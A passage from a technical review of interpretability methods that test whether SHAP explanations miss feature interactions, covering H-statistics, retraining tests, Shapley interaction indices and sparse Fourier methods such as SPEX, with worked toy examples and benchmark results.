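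A low R² can come from interactions, poor estimates or the way SHAP weights coalitions. An ordinary least-squares regression of v(S) on which features are present helps separate these causes, because it gives the best R² that any additive scores can reach. For the gate model, the best R² is also 0.5, so the loss comes entirely from interactions. The result is different for a model that outputs 1 only when a, b and c are all 1, with a baseline of 0. Each feature has a SHAP value of 1/3, and R² is −0.90, which is worse than predicting the mean for every coalition. The best additive scores reach 0.43. SHAP does worse because its values have to add up to 1 for the full coalition, which makes its predictions too high for coalitions of one or two features.

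R² also depends on which coalitions the analyst samples. If each of 20 features has a 50% chance of being kept, 88% of the coalitions keep between 7 and 13 features, and only about 0.02% remove two or fewer, so the score mostly reflects inputs with around half the features missing. An analyst who cares about the effect of removing one or two features should sample those coalitions separately. R² doesn't show which features interact or how they interact. For example, AND and OR both have an R² of 1/3 when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0.

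A related method, *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021), measures what Shapley values leave out for each feature. It treats Shapley values geometrically, as an orthogonal projection, and uses the part that the projection discards. For the gate model, the coalitions are the corners of a cube, and adding a feature is a step along an edge. Feature a adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to b, −1 to c, and 0 to b and c together. If a did not interact with the other features, these four steps would be equal.

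The method looks for a function on the corners that changes by these amounts along a's edges and stays constant along all the others. If a interacts with other features, no such function exists, so the method uses the least-squares fit. That function's rise from the empty coalition to the full one is a's SHAP value, and the remaining error is a's residual. In the gate model, the squared length of the residual is 1 for a and 1/2 each for b and c, so a has the largest residual even though its SHAP value is zero. *Shapley Residuals* proposes using residuals as a warning against reading too much into SHAP values. Calculating residuals exactly requires all 2^d coalitions, and a large residual doesn't show which other features are involved.

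### An additive copy of the model

Another test trains an additive model h to imitate the original model f. The training targets are f's predictions, not the true outcomes, because matching f's accuracy is not enough. On cases held out from training, the gap is

gap = [ sum over cases of (f(x) − h(x))² ] / [ sum over cases of (f(x) − mean of f)² ]

The gap is 0 if an additive copy reproduces f exactly. For XOR with fair, independent bits, the gap is 1 because the best additive copy always predicts 1/2.

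Correlated features can shrink the gap, the share of the model's variance that its best additive copy leaves unexplained, even when the model has a strong interaction. Suppose f = x1·x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The best additive copy explains 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)² of the variance, so the gap is 100% when ρ = 0, 36% when ρ = 0.5 and only 1% when ρ = 0.9. When the correlation is high, x1 and x2 are nearly equal in the data, so their product is close to the average of their squares, which is additive.

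Marginal SHAP also runs the model on inputs such as x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, where the product is −4 and the average of the squares is 4. A small gap therefore shows that an additive description works for real cases, but marginal SHAP may still be dividing an interaction between the features.

A small gap doesn't show that conditional SHAP values are faithful either, although Enouen and Liu suggest trusting SHAP in that case. The model x1 + x2 is additive, so it has no gap, but if its features are correlated, conditional SHAP mixes their contributions. A gap that no additive model can close is more informative, because it means the model has interactions under either removal rule.

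A large gap may be due to interactions, or only to poor training of the additive copy. Enouen and Liu recognise both possibilities, and note that the gap is extremely large for images and text, where additive models are hard to train well. One check is to train a second copy that also allows functions of two features. If this closes the gap, pair interactions explain most of it. If it does not, the cause may be higher-order interactions or poor training. Another check is to apply the same training procedure to the predictions of a model known to be additive. The gap should then be close to zero.

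Because the gap is an average, it can miss an interaction that affects few people. For example, a lending model might be additive for 99% of applicants and depend on a gate for the other 1%. The gap could be tiny even though the gate determines the outcome for everyone in that 1%.

### Second-order differences for one prediction

For a single prediction, Oh compares a feature's effect in two settings. Let x be the input and z a background case. For feature i, the test calculates

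d(i) = f(x) − f(x with i from z) − f(z with i from x) + f(z)

The first two terms give the effect of i when the other features have their actual values. The last two subtract its effect when the others come from the background case. If i enters the model additively, the two effects are equal and d(i) is 0. Because d(i) is the second-order difference between i and all the other features as a block, the analyst doesn't need to guess which features interact with i.

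A second stage looks for the partner. It changes two features and keeps all the others at their actual values:

d(i, j) = f(x) − f(x with i from z) − f(x with j from z) + f(x with i and j from z)

Testing every pair becomes slow as the number of features grows. Oh therefore uses the first stage to rank features and tests only pairs among the top 12. For models with 50 features, this reduces the number of pairs from 1,225 to 66, and in Oh's timings it reduced the average time per prediction from 41 seconds to 4.

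The gate model shows how the screening can fail. The table gives d(i) at a = b = c = 1 for three background cases, then the equally weighted averages over all eight possible cases.

| Feature | z = (0, 0, 0) | z = (0, 0, 1) | z = (0, 1, 0) | Mean over eight cases | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| c | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

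With the single baseline (0, 0, 0), the first stage gives 0, 1 and −1 and misses a. An analyst who then tests only b with c gets 0 − (−1) − 1 + 0 = 0 and finds no interaction. Feature a interacts with b and c in opposite directions, and the effects cancel because the baseline changes b and c together. With the background case (0, 0, 1), c stays at its actual value and a gets a score of 1. With (0, 1, 0), a gets −1, so the signed mean is 0 again. Only the mean absolute value over varied background cases shows that all three features interact, and Oh uses it for the screening.

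Small errors no longer cancel when absolute values are averaged. Tree models change their output in steps, and Oh notes that single background cases can make a feature look interactive even when its effect is additive in the process that produced the data. A small mean absolute value is therefore normal for a tree model. The signed mean also needs enough background cases. Its variation between repeated samples was about 25% of the feature's total effect with 10 cases, 8% with 100 and 3% with 500.

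The sign of d(i) does not show how a feature acts, since d(i) can average −1/4 both for OR with both inputs active and for AND with one input inactive. Oh separates the two cases by measuring the effect of the other features without i, f(x with i from z) − f(z), which averages +1/4 for OR and −1/4 for AND in the same example. Oh labels the feature "redundant" in the OR case and "gated" in the AND case.

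On real data, SHAP values often hide such differences. In a random forest that predicts wine quality, alcohol had nearly the same SHAP value for two wines, 0.170 and 0.175, but its interaction effect was 0.008 for one and 0.078 for the other. Across four datasets, Oh compared pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values and confident labels, and 45–57% of the pairs had different labels.

Averaging over people can also hide interactions. In a model of medical insurance charges, the interaction effect of smoking averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, and −$8,804 for smokers below 30. The first figure comes from only seven people, but the change of sign at 30 is clear in Oh's results.

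A pair score can be nonzero even when the model has no interaction between just two features. If a model outputs 1 when a, b and c are all 1, and 0 otherwise, every pair scores 1 at that input with a baseline of 0, though the only interaction involves all three features. Replacing one or two features at a time can also create impossible inputs, as can other tests that use marginal removal.

### Friedman's H-statistic

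The H-statistic gives the strength of an interaction over a whole dataset. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built it from partial dependence functions. The partial dependence of a feature at a given value is the average prediction when every background case takes that value for the feature and keeps its own values for the rest. This is v for a coalition of one feature under marginal removal, now treated as a function of the feature's value. The partial dependence of a pair works the same way with two features. After shifting each function to have a mean of zero, the statistic for features j and k is

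H²(j, k) = [ sum over cases of (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² ] / [ sum over cases of F_jk² ]

The numerator measures what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two single-feature effects. For XOR, F_a and F_b are zero everywhere and F_ab is 1/2 or −1/2, so H² = 1. For an additive model, H² = 0.

Another version compares one feature with all the others together. It replaces F_jk with the full prediction and F_k with the partial dependence on every feature except j. It can find interactions that don't appear in the partial dependence on any pair of features. For example, the three-bit parity model outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Its partial dependence on every pair is flat, so the pair statistic is 0/0, but the one-against-the-rest statistic is 1 for each bit.

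Unrealistic inputs affect the H-statistic because they affect partial dependence. For x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.9, the partial dependence at each value of x1 averages over values of x2 that rarely or never occur with it. These averages are zero, so H² is 1, the highest possible value. The additive copy of the same model had a gap of 1%. Both results are correct, because the model multiplies its features but an additive model would give almost the same predictions on real cases. For a flexible model trained on such data, though, H² may depend on how the model extrapolates to feature combinations missing from the data.

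The denominator of H² causes a different problem: it measures the pair's total effect, so strong main effects make the interaction look small. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives the example 10·x1 + x1·x2 + ε·x3·x4, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 and ε is a tiny fitting error. The real interaction, x1·x2, has H² = 1/101. The spurious one, x3·x4, has H² = 1 however small ε is, because x3 and x4 have no main effects. Ranking pairs by the numerator alone avoids this problem.

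Herbinger and colleagues observe that no particular value of H² counts as high or low, even though the scale runs from 0 to 1. Nearly every flexible model has a positive value for every pair of features, because it fits some noise. Friedman and Popescu suggested measuring how large H² gets when the data contain no interactions. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes the procedure, which trains new models on artificial datasets of this kind and calculates H² for each model. If the original value is larger than nearly all of these, it is unlikely to be an artefact of training.

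H² describes the fitted model, including any spurious interaction that the model learned from noise and uses in its predictions. The comparison with retrained models tests whether the data contain an interaction. A researcher studying what causes default needs that comparison. A bank that has to explain a rejection needs H² itself, because the applicant's score depends on the model's interaction whether or not it exists in the population.

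### Confidence intervals from retraining

Another way to test for interactions in the data is to see how much predictive accuracy depends on them. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, train models with and without the features in question. (The name stands for interaction leave-one-covariate-out.) Let Δ(j) be the increase in prediction error when the learning algorithm has to do without feature j, and Δ(j, k) the increase when it has neither j nor k. Then

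iLOCO(j, k) = Δ(j) + Δ(k) − Δ(j, k)

The table applies this to three noise-free models of fair bits, using squared error. The bits are independent except in the last row.

| Model | Δ(a) | Δ(b) | Δ(a, b) | iLOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a + b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a, where b is a copy of a | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

Losing either bit of XOR destroys all the predictive information, so losing the second costs nothing more, and the score is positive. With copies, either feature can replace the other, so only losing both does any damage. Little and colleagues present the negative score as a useful sign that two features are important but correlated. The drawback is that a pair that interacts and also overlaps can have a score near zero. (Their general formula for larger groups gives pairs the opposite sign from this definition.)

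For independent features and squared error, the score equals the variance due to all interactions that contain both j and k, including those that also involve other features. It can therefore detect a three-way interaction that the pair version of H² misses.

The data-splitting version calculates a confidence interval by training the models on one part of the data and measuring the error difference for each case in the other part. With n test cases, the 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. This method requires few assumptions about the data or the type of model. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from the test cases, and it applies only to the models trained on that split, because another split would produce different models.

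For 50 features, the method requires training one full model, 50 models that each leave out one feature, and 1,225 that each leave out two. The second version avoids this by training many small models, each on a random subset of cases and features. It finds the error without feature j by averaging the predictions of the models whose subsets excluded j. Once the small models are trained, testing another pair takes almost no extra computation. But this version works only on an ensemble built this way, so it can't examine a model that a bank or hospital already uses.

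Gao and Sun describe how both versions can falsely detect interactions between irrelevant features. In the data-splitting version, each retrained model has its own fitting errors, so the score is rarely exactly zero even if neither feature matters. With enough test cases, the interval becomes narrow enough to exclude zero. In the ensemble version, selecting the models without feature j changes how often every other feature appears among them, which changes their combined predictions even for an additive function.

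### Testing every pair at once

Testing many pairs also produces false positives. If none of 1,225 pairs interact and each has a 95% confidence interval with correct coverage, about 61 of the intervals will exclude zero by chance. A correction for multiple testing requires a smaller p-value for each pair. Tests that get their p-values from retraining, such as the comparison of H² with models trained on artificial data, then need many more retrained models, because the smallest possible p-value with B of them is 1/(B + 1). Gao and Sun calculate that reporting three interactions among 1,225 pairs would take about 63,000 retrained models, or about five days on one graphics processor.

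Their own method, LENS, trains only two. It divides the data into three parts, trains a discovery model on the first and a confirmation model on the second, and uses the third for testing. The procedure for each pair has four steps:

1. Build a table of average predictions for combinations of the two features' values, using the discovery model.
2. Subtract the row and column means and add back the overall mean, which removes the main effects. For XOR, the table of 0s and 1s becomes a table of −1/2 and 1/2. The root mean square of the cells is the interaction's strength.
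3. Build the same kind of table from the confirmation model and calculate how much of the discovery pattern it reproduces. If r and r′ are the two tables, the share is the average of r × r′ over all cells, divided by the average of r².
4. Test whether the reproduced strength is above a minimum.

The minimum is the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions. A Benjamini–Yekutieli correction then limits the expected share of false results among the reported pairs to 5%. The tests all use the same two models, so they may depend on one another, but this correction is valid under any form of dependence.

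Replication can show that a strong interaction is unreliable, as it did in one split of a dataset of 678,013 French motor insurance policies. Vehicle age and brand had the strongest interaction in the discovery model, and the confirmation model reproduced 78% of it. Much of it came from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for the brand's older cars. Vehicle age and region ranked fifth out of 36 pairs by strength, but the confirmation model reproduced only 3% of their interaction. Both models had learned regional corrections for new cars, each from a few hundred to a few thousand cars per region, and the corrections mostly disagreed.

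The minimum interaction strength matters more than the significance level. This dataset leaves about 179,000 policies for testing, so the standard errors are tiny and nearly every pair is far above or below the threshold. In the simulations, changing the significance level from 1% to 20% altered none of the results. By choosing the threshold, the analyst decides how large an interaction must be to matter. Gao and Sun suggest basing it on the application, for example a 1% change in the claim rate.

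LENS can miss real interactions and report false ones. Each model is trained on only a third of the data, which makes weak interactions hard to confirm. Averaging over the other features can also cancel out an interaction, as with the three-bit parity model or an effect that has opposite signs in two groups. If x3 is a noisy copy of x1, both models may use x3 in place of x1 for part of the product x1·x2. The interaction between x3 and x2 then replicates even though it is not part of the process that generated the data.

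Replication tests what a learning algorithm learns consistently, which can differ from what is in the data. Suppose x1 and x2 are independently 1 or −1, and the true outcome is additive, p·x1 + q·x2. A small decision tree might split first on x1, and then on x2 only where x1 = 1. Its output includes the interaction (q/2)·x1·x2, and every tree of this shape will include it, however much data it is trained on. A scientist would call this a false discovery, but the interaction is real in the tree's predictions, and SHAP would divide it between x1 and x2.

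## Shapley interaction indices

An analyst can report a model's interactions by scoring groups of features as well as single ones. Several extensions of the Shapley value compute such scores. Three of them, k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give the same scores when no interaction in the model involves more features than the largest group scored. Otherwise, their scores for the same group can differ even in sign, so a reader needs to know which one was used.

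### Averaging second-order differences

The second-order difference of two features can depend on which other features are present. For a coalition T that contains neither a nor b, let

Δ(ab | T) = v(T ∪ {a, b}) − v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T ∪ {b}) + v(T)

If T is empty, this is m(ab). If T contains all the other features, it is the quantity in Oh's pair test. The Shapley interaction index (SII), which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages over every possible T:

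SII(ab) = sum over all T without a and b of  [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × Δ(ab | T)

The fraction is again a probability. Suppose a and b join as a single player, in a random order with the other d − 2 features. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of T come before them. An equivalent formula is

SII(ab) = sum over all S containing a and b of  m(S) / (|S| − 1)

so a pair gets its own term in full, half of every triple term it belongs to, a third of every four-way term, and so on.

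In the gate model ab − ac, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the second-order difference of a and b is 1 whether or not c is present, so the pair ab scores 1. The same calculation gives −1 for ac and 0 for bc.

A three-way AND outputs 1 only if a, b and c are all 1. The second-order difference of a and b is 0 when c is missing and 1 when c is present, so the pair scores 1/2. The other two pairs also score 1/2 by symmetry, although no pair affects the output without the third feature.

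### Making the scores add up

SII scores do not add up to the prediction. The SHAP values of the single features already add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference prediction, and SII also gives scores to groups of features. In the three-way AND, the SHAP values add up to 1 and the pair scores add up to 3/2. For an AND of ten features, the scores of all single features and groups add up to 186, although the model never outputs more than 1.

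Three indices fix the total in different ways. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, also called k-SII, which keep the SII scores for the largest groups and correct the scores of smaller ones. At order 2, each pair keeps its SII score, and each feature gives up half the score of every pair it belongs to:

k-SII(a) = φ(a) − 1/2 × sum over all other features j of SII(aj)

The SHAP interaction values for tree models, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2020, are the Shapley interaction index at order 2. The standard software returns them as a table with a row and a column for each feature. It splits each pair's score equally between two entries, so a reader who looks up only one will underestimate the interaction by half.

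The Shapley-Taylor index, also from 2020, gives each group below the top order only its own term m(S). It divides each interaction above the top order equally among the top-order groups inside it. At order 2, a feature's score is therefore its effect when no other feature is present, and interactions among three or more features are divided among the pairs they contain.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the regression that produces SHAP values by adding a predictor for each group of features up to the chosen order. The predictor is 1 if the whole group is present and 0 otherwise. The regression keeps the same weights on coalitions and must still fit the empty and full coalitions exactly. The fitted coefficients are the scores, so no other scores of that order have a smaller weighted error under the same constraint.

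For single features, the linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms determine a unique index. Tsai and colleagues explain that these axioms extend naturally to groups, but no longer determine a single index once the order is above 1. Shapley-Taylor becomes unique by adding an axiom about where high-order interactions go, and Faith-Shap by requiring the scores to come from a regression of this kind. Tsai and colleagues consider the Faith-Shap requirement more natural, which is reasonable if the purpose is to approximate the model across coalitions, but the four axioms don't require it.

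All three indices describe the gate model exactly at order 2. For k-SII, each feature's individual score is its SHAP value minus half the sum of its pair scores. The pair score is 1 for a and b, and −1 for a and c. The individual scores are therefore 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for b, −1/2 + 1/2 = 0 for c, and 0 − (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for a. Only the two pair scores are nonzero, and they show that a matters even though its SHAP value is 0.

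### A negative effect that the model doesn't have

The three-way AND has a third-order interaction, which an order-2 explanation has to assign to lower-order terms. The table shows how each index assigns it. Reconstruction R² weights all eight coalitions equally.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of scores | Reconstruction R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values (order 1) | 1/3 | none | 1 | −0.90 |
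| SII up to order 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | −6.62 |
| k-SII of order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Shapley-Taylor of order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap of order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.81 |

k-SII subtracts half the sum of each feature's two pairwise scores, 1/2 + 1/2, from its SHAP value of 1/3, which leaves −1/6. The output is 0 when only one or two features are present, but these scores suggest that each feature lowers the output on its own and raises it in combination with any one other feature. Faith-Shap gives the same scores because −1/6 and 1/2 happen to be the best compromise across the coalitions, so choosing the most accurate index does not remove the problem. Shapley-Taylor gives the correct main effects but still assigns positive scores to pairs that have no effect by themselves, and it reconstructs the output less accurately.

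Pair scores can cancel, just as SHAP values do. Take the model abc − abe at a = b = c = e = 1, with a baseline of 0. When a and b are both 1, the output is c − e, and otherwise it is 0. The pair ab gets +1/2 from abc and −1/2 from −abe, so its k-SII score is 0, even though a and b together determine whether c and e affect the output. This is the same cancellation as in the gate example, one order higher. Bordt and von Luxburg note that, in general, different models can share the same scores at any order below the number of features.

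In an order-2 explanation from k-SII, Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, a feature's main effect plus half the score of every pair it belongs to equals its SHAP value. For the three-way AND, this sum is −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3 under k-SII and Faith-Shap, and 0 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor. A negative main effect in an order-2 explanation therefore doesn't contradict a positive SHAP value.

### Eleven workers

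The indices can differ much more than they do for the AND. Tsai and colleagues use an invented game with 11 workers. A single worker produces nothing, while a team of two or more produces one unit per member, minus p for every pair, because any two people may fail to cooperate. For p = 0.1, a team of five has 10 pairs and produces 5 − 10 × 0.1 = 4 units.

| Index of order 2, p = 0.1 | Each worker | Each pair | Output implied for a team of five |
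|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 3.9 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each worker a score of 0 because it counts only what that worker produces alone. The scores of the 55 pairs must then add up to the full team's output of 5.5 units, so each pair gets a positive score even though it actually does slight harm. The k-SII pair score averages second-order differences over teams of every size. The difference is 1.9 with no other workers, −1.1 with one, and −0.1 for each of the eight larger sizes, so the score is exactly 0. Faith-Shap approximately recovers the rule that generated the game.

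Tsai and colleagues chose this example to favour their index, and it does so through an oddity in the smallest teams. The Shapley-Taylor score of 0 would be correct for someone who wants to know what a worker produces alone. But people rarely ask what a model would predict from one feature with everything else missing, so Faith-Shap seems the better choice for reconstructing a model's behaviour. An analyst comparing results with the tree software will need k-SII.

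### Choosing an order

A feature's individual score can change with the order of the explanation. In the three-way AND, each feature's k-SII score is 1/3 at order 1, −1/6 at order 2 and 0 at order 3. Such changes are useful because any change in a k-SII explanation from one order to the next means that the model has interactions above the lower order.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, a Python package that computes all of these indices, and measure how well each index reconstructs a model at every order. They score the reconstruction by R², using weights like those of the SHAP regression. Their benchmark includes models of census income (14 features), bicycle rentals (12) and California house prices (8), as well as image and text classifiers. For cases with up to 16 features, they evaluated every coalition in advance (up to 65,536), so those results contain no estimation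 error.

Going from SHAP values to pair scores greatly improved R² for real models. Adding higher orders generally improved it further, and at the highest order every index reconstructs the model exactly. Faith-Shap never gets worse as orders are added, because it minimises the reconstruction error, but the other two indices can. Muschalik and colleagues nevertheless call k-SII a good default, citing its consistency with SII.

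They also tested synthetic models with a single interaction of varying size, and found that larger interactions are harder to reconstruct. When all coalitions are weighted equally, increasing the AND model from three features to four lowers the order-2 R² from 0.81 to 0.38 for Faith-Shap, from 0.81 to 0.29 for k-SII, and from 0.62 to −0.24 for Shapley-Taylor.

A sensible procedure is to start at order 1, measure R² on new coalitions, and raise the order until R² improves too little to matter. If R² is still low at order 2, there is little reason to trust the signs of individual scores, as the AND example shows.

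The number of scores a reader can take in also limits the order of an explanation. With 20 features, an explanation has 20 scores at order 1, 210 at order 2 and 1,350 at order 3. Muschalik and colleagues warn that displays of high-order interactions could overload people and lead them to misread the model. An analyst can show only the largest scores, but then the displayed scores no longer add up to the prediction, and the R² of the full explanation doesn't apply to them.

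There may be no interaction order that is both readable and accurate. Bordt and von Luxburg average the number of features in a model's interactions, weighting each group S by the absolute value of its term m(S). The average is 2 for the gate model. A random forest that predicted income from census data relied on interactions among many features at once. For a model like that, running the model directly to answer a narrow question may be better than publishing a long list of scores.

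### The cost of exact scores

Computing an exact interaction score for even one pair requires v for every coalition, as computing exact SHAP values does. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, from about a million for 20 features to about a billion for 30. With 100 background cases, explaining one input with 20 features takes about 105 million predictions. Tree models are an exception because both their interaction scores and their SHAP values can be computed exactly without evaluating every coalition.

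Converting coalition values into interaction scores takes further computation, even when all the values are available. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) addresses this step for Faith-Shap and reports that the existing exact code builds a matrix with a row and a column for every coalition. For 20 features, that matrix would have about a trillion entries and take up roughly 9 terabytes at standard precision.

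Their method avoids the matrix by working in two steps. It first computes every m(S) by going through the features one at a time, subtracting the value of each coalition without the feature from the value of the same coalition with it. It then spreads the interactions above the chosen order over the smaller groups. Each group's share depends only on the sizes of the group and the interaction, so the algorithm needs to track two counts instead of the identities of all the features.

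On six datasets with 8 to 20 features, TT-FSI was up to 280 times faster than a baseline implementation and used up to 290 times less memory. It handled 20 features in under ten seconds. This makes it easier to check approximate methods against exact answers, but it does not reduce the number of model runs. If one run of a large language model takes a second, evaluating a million coalitions still takes 12 days.

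### Interactions in long texts

A film review can have hundreds of words, which is too many to evaluate every coalition or score every group. A text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem manageable by assuming that only a few groups matter. One example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". First-order methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment negative. The positive meaning comes from the double negative, which SPEX reports as an interaction.

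SPEX (Spectral Explainer) writes the value function as a sum of parity functions, which is a kind of Fourier transform:

v(S) = sum over all groups T of  (−1)^(number of T's members in S) × F(T)

The coefficient F(T) measures how much the output depends on whether the text keeps an odd or an even number of the words in T. The method assumes that most coefficients are close to zero. It chooses masks in structured batches, so that each batch yields sums of coefficients instead of individual ones. If the assumption holds, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. Shifting the masks in a known way then flips or keeps the sign of that coefficient depending on which words are in T, so the pattern of signs identifies those words.

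Small coefficients add noise to the pattern, so SPEX designs the shifts with an error-correcting code and decodes the group from the noisy signs. With the settings used in the experiments, SPEX needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) model runs for n words. That is about 25,000 runs for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000, so a text ten times as long needs only about 50% more runs.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. It reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% better than first-order methods on inputs too long for other interaction indices. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. This agreement is encouraging but closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, since a model could reach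 the right answer from other sentences. The R² results are better evidence of faithfulness.

Another case used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong answer about pulling the lever 92.1% of the time. SHAP assigned the largest negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation better than the SHAP values do, but testing it directly would require rewording the puzzle and checking whether the error goes away.

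### Fewer model runs

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reduces the number by using another regularity. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the groups that leave out one of its words usually do too. In 20 examples each from sentiment analysis and image captioning, more than 80% of these smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

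Boosted decision trees are good at finding interactions because they build them up one split at a time. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, records the language model's outputs, and trains boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set in two of the tasks. ProxySPEX can use the coefficients it keeps to compute SHAP values, Faith-Shap scores and other indices without running the language model again.

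The experiments used 2 to 8 times n log₂(n) model runs for an input with n features:

| Task | Features | Model | Runs per input, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 256–512 words | DistilBERT | 4,100–36,900 |
| Questions on several articles (HotpotQA) | 64–128 sentences | Llama 3.1 8B | 770–7,200 |
| Questions on a paragraph (DROP) | 256–512 words | Llama 3 8B | 4,100–36,900 |
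| Matching images and captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP | 710–4,400 |

For the question-answering tasks, v is based on the probability of the model's original answer after masking. ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs about 15–25% better than the first-order baseline and matched SPEX with roughly a tenth of the model runs. Removing the features it ranked most influential also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the baseline chose.

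The first-order baseline was LASSO, an additive regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out because it had scored an R² below 0 on this kind of test in earlier experiments. That score exaggerates SHAP's weakness, because random masks hide about half the words, and SHAP's regression gives such texts little weight, while LASSO fits them directly. Comparing ProxySPEX with LASSO is therefore the fairer way to measure what interactions add, although the result applies mainly to texts with half their words missing.

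The shortcut relies on important interactions containing smaller groups that also matter. A three-bit parity model has one large coefficient for all three bits and none for any pair or single bit. No first split improves the trees' predictions, so they are likely to miss the interaction. SPEX can find it because it doesn't need the smaller groups, but it can fail when many interactions matter at once. Both methods' scores describe an approximation of the language model, so the approximation's R² should be reported with them.

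Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, improve on the stand-in approach with a method called ProxySHAP. It too trains boosted trees on masked outputs, but it extracts the interaction scores with an algorithm whose cost doesn't grow exponentially with the depth of the trees. It can then correct for the trees' errors. Because the indices are linear,

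score for v = score for the trees + score for (v − the trees)

The first part is exact, and the second is estimated from the same sampled coalitions. Adding this estimate makes the scores converge to the right values as the sample grows to include every coalition.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Without its correction, it worked on inputs with more than 1,000 features. The correction is worthwhile mainly below 30 features. Its variance grows with n^(k−1) divided by the number of coalitions, where n is the number of features and k is the interaction order, so three-way scores for 100 features need far more than 10,000 coalitions. When explaining CLIP on inputs with 60 to 72 features, using the correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the result.

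Many of the tabular models in these tests were boosted trees, which favours a method that approximates models with boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that its advantage also holds for transformers and graph networks. Most of their tests measure how far the estimates are from the true index, but even a perfect estimate of the SII would give each pair in a three-way AND a score of 1/2.

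### Why paired samples help

Interactions also affect how accurately ordinary SHAP values can be estimated. KernelSHAP fits an additive model to sampled coalitions, so any interaction acts like noise when the sample is small. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) instead fits a model with interaction terms, then divides each term equally among its features to get SHAP values. This improved the estimates, and adding three-way terms improved them further.

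Many programs already use a simpler method called paired sampling. Whenever they sample a coalition S, they also evaluate its complement, the features that S leaves out. The PolySHAP paper proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same SHAP estimates as a fit with all the pair terms, provided the sample is large enough for that fit. With paired sampling, a larger model therefore improves the estimates only once it includes three-way terms.

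For example, the four coalitions for 2a + 3b + 4ab form two pairs of complements. The full coalition minus the empty one is 9 − 0 = 9, and a alone minus b alone is 2 − 3 = −1. The SHAP values, 4 for a and 5 for b, match both differences, since 4 + 5 = 9 and 4 − 5 = −1, even though the additive model fits neither single-feature coalition. In general, subtracting the complement's value turns every pair interaction into a sum of single-feature effects. This doesn't work for three-way interactions. In the three-way AND, a alone minus b and c together is 0, but the SHAP values give 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

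*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general explanation. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2. SHAP values depend only on the odd part, and paired sampling separates the two parts. The same argument proves a conjecture from the PolySHAP paper that, with paired samples, a fit of any odd order from 3 up gives the same SHAP values as a fit of the next even order.

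OddSHAP fits only the odd part and uses ProxySPEX to choose which interactions to include. On a crime dataset with 101 features and about 11,000 evaluations of v, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for an improved version of KernelSHAP. OddSHAP had the best average rank among 11 estimators across eight tasks.

More accurate estimates of SHAP values don't reveal interactions. AND and OR, for example, have the same SHAP values because they differ only in their even part, which doesn't affect them. Their odd parts are the same because, in both models, the value of the full coalition minus that of the empty one is 1, and the value of a alone minus that of b alone is 0.

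## Experiments in which the right answer is known

When a model is trained on real loan or patient data, the correct explanation is unknown, so a test can only compare one imperfect measurement with another. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a formula with known interactions, generating data from it, and checking whether a method finds those interactions.

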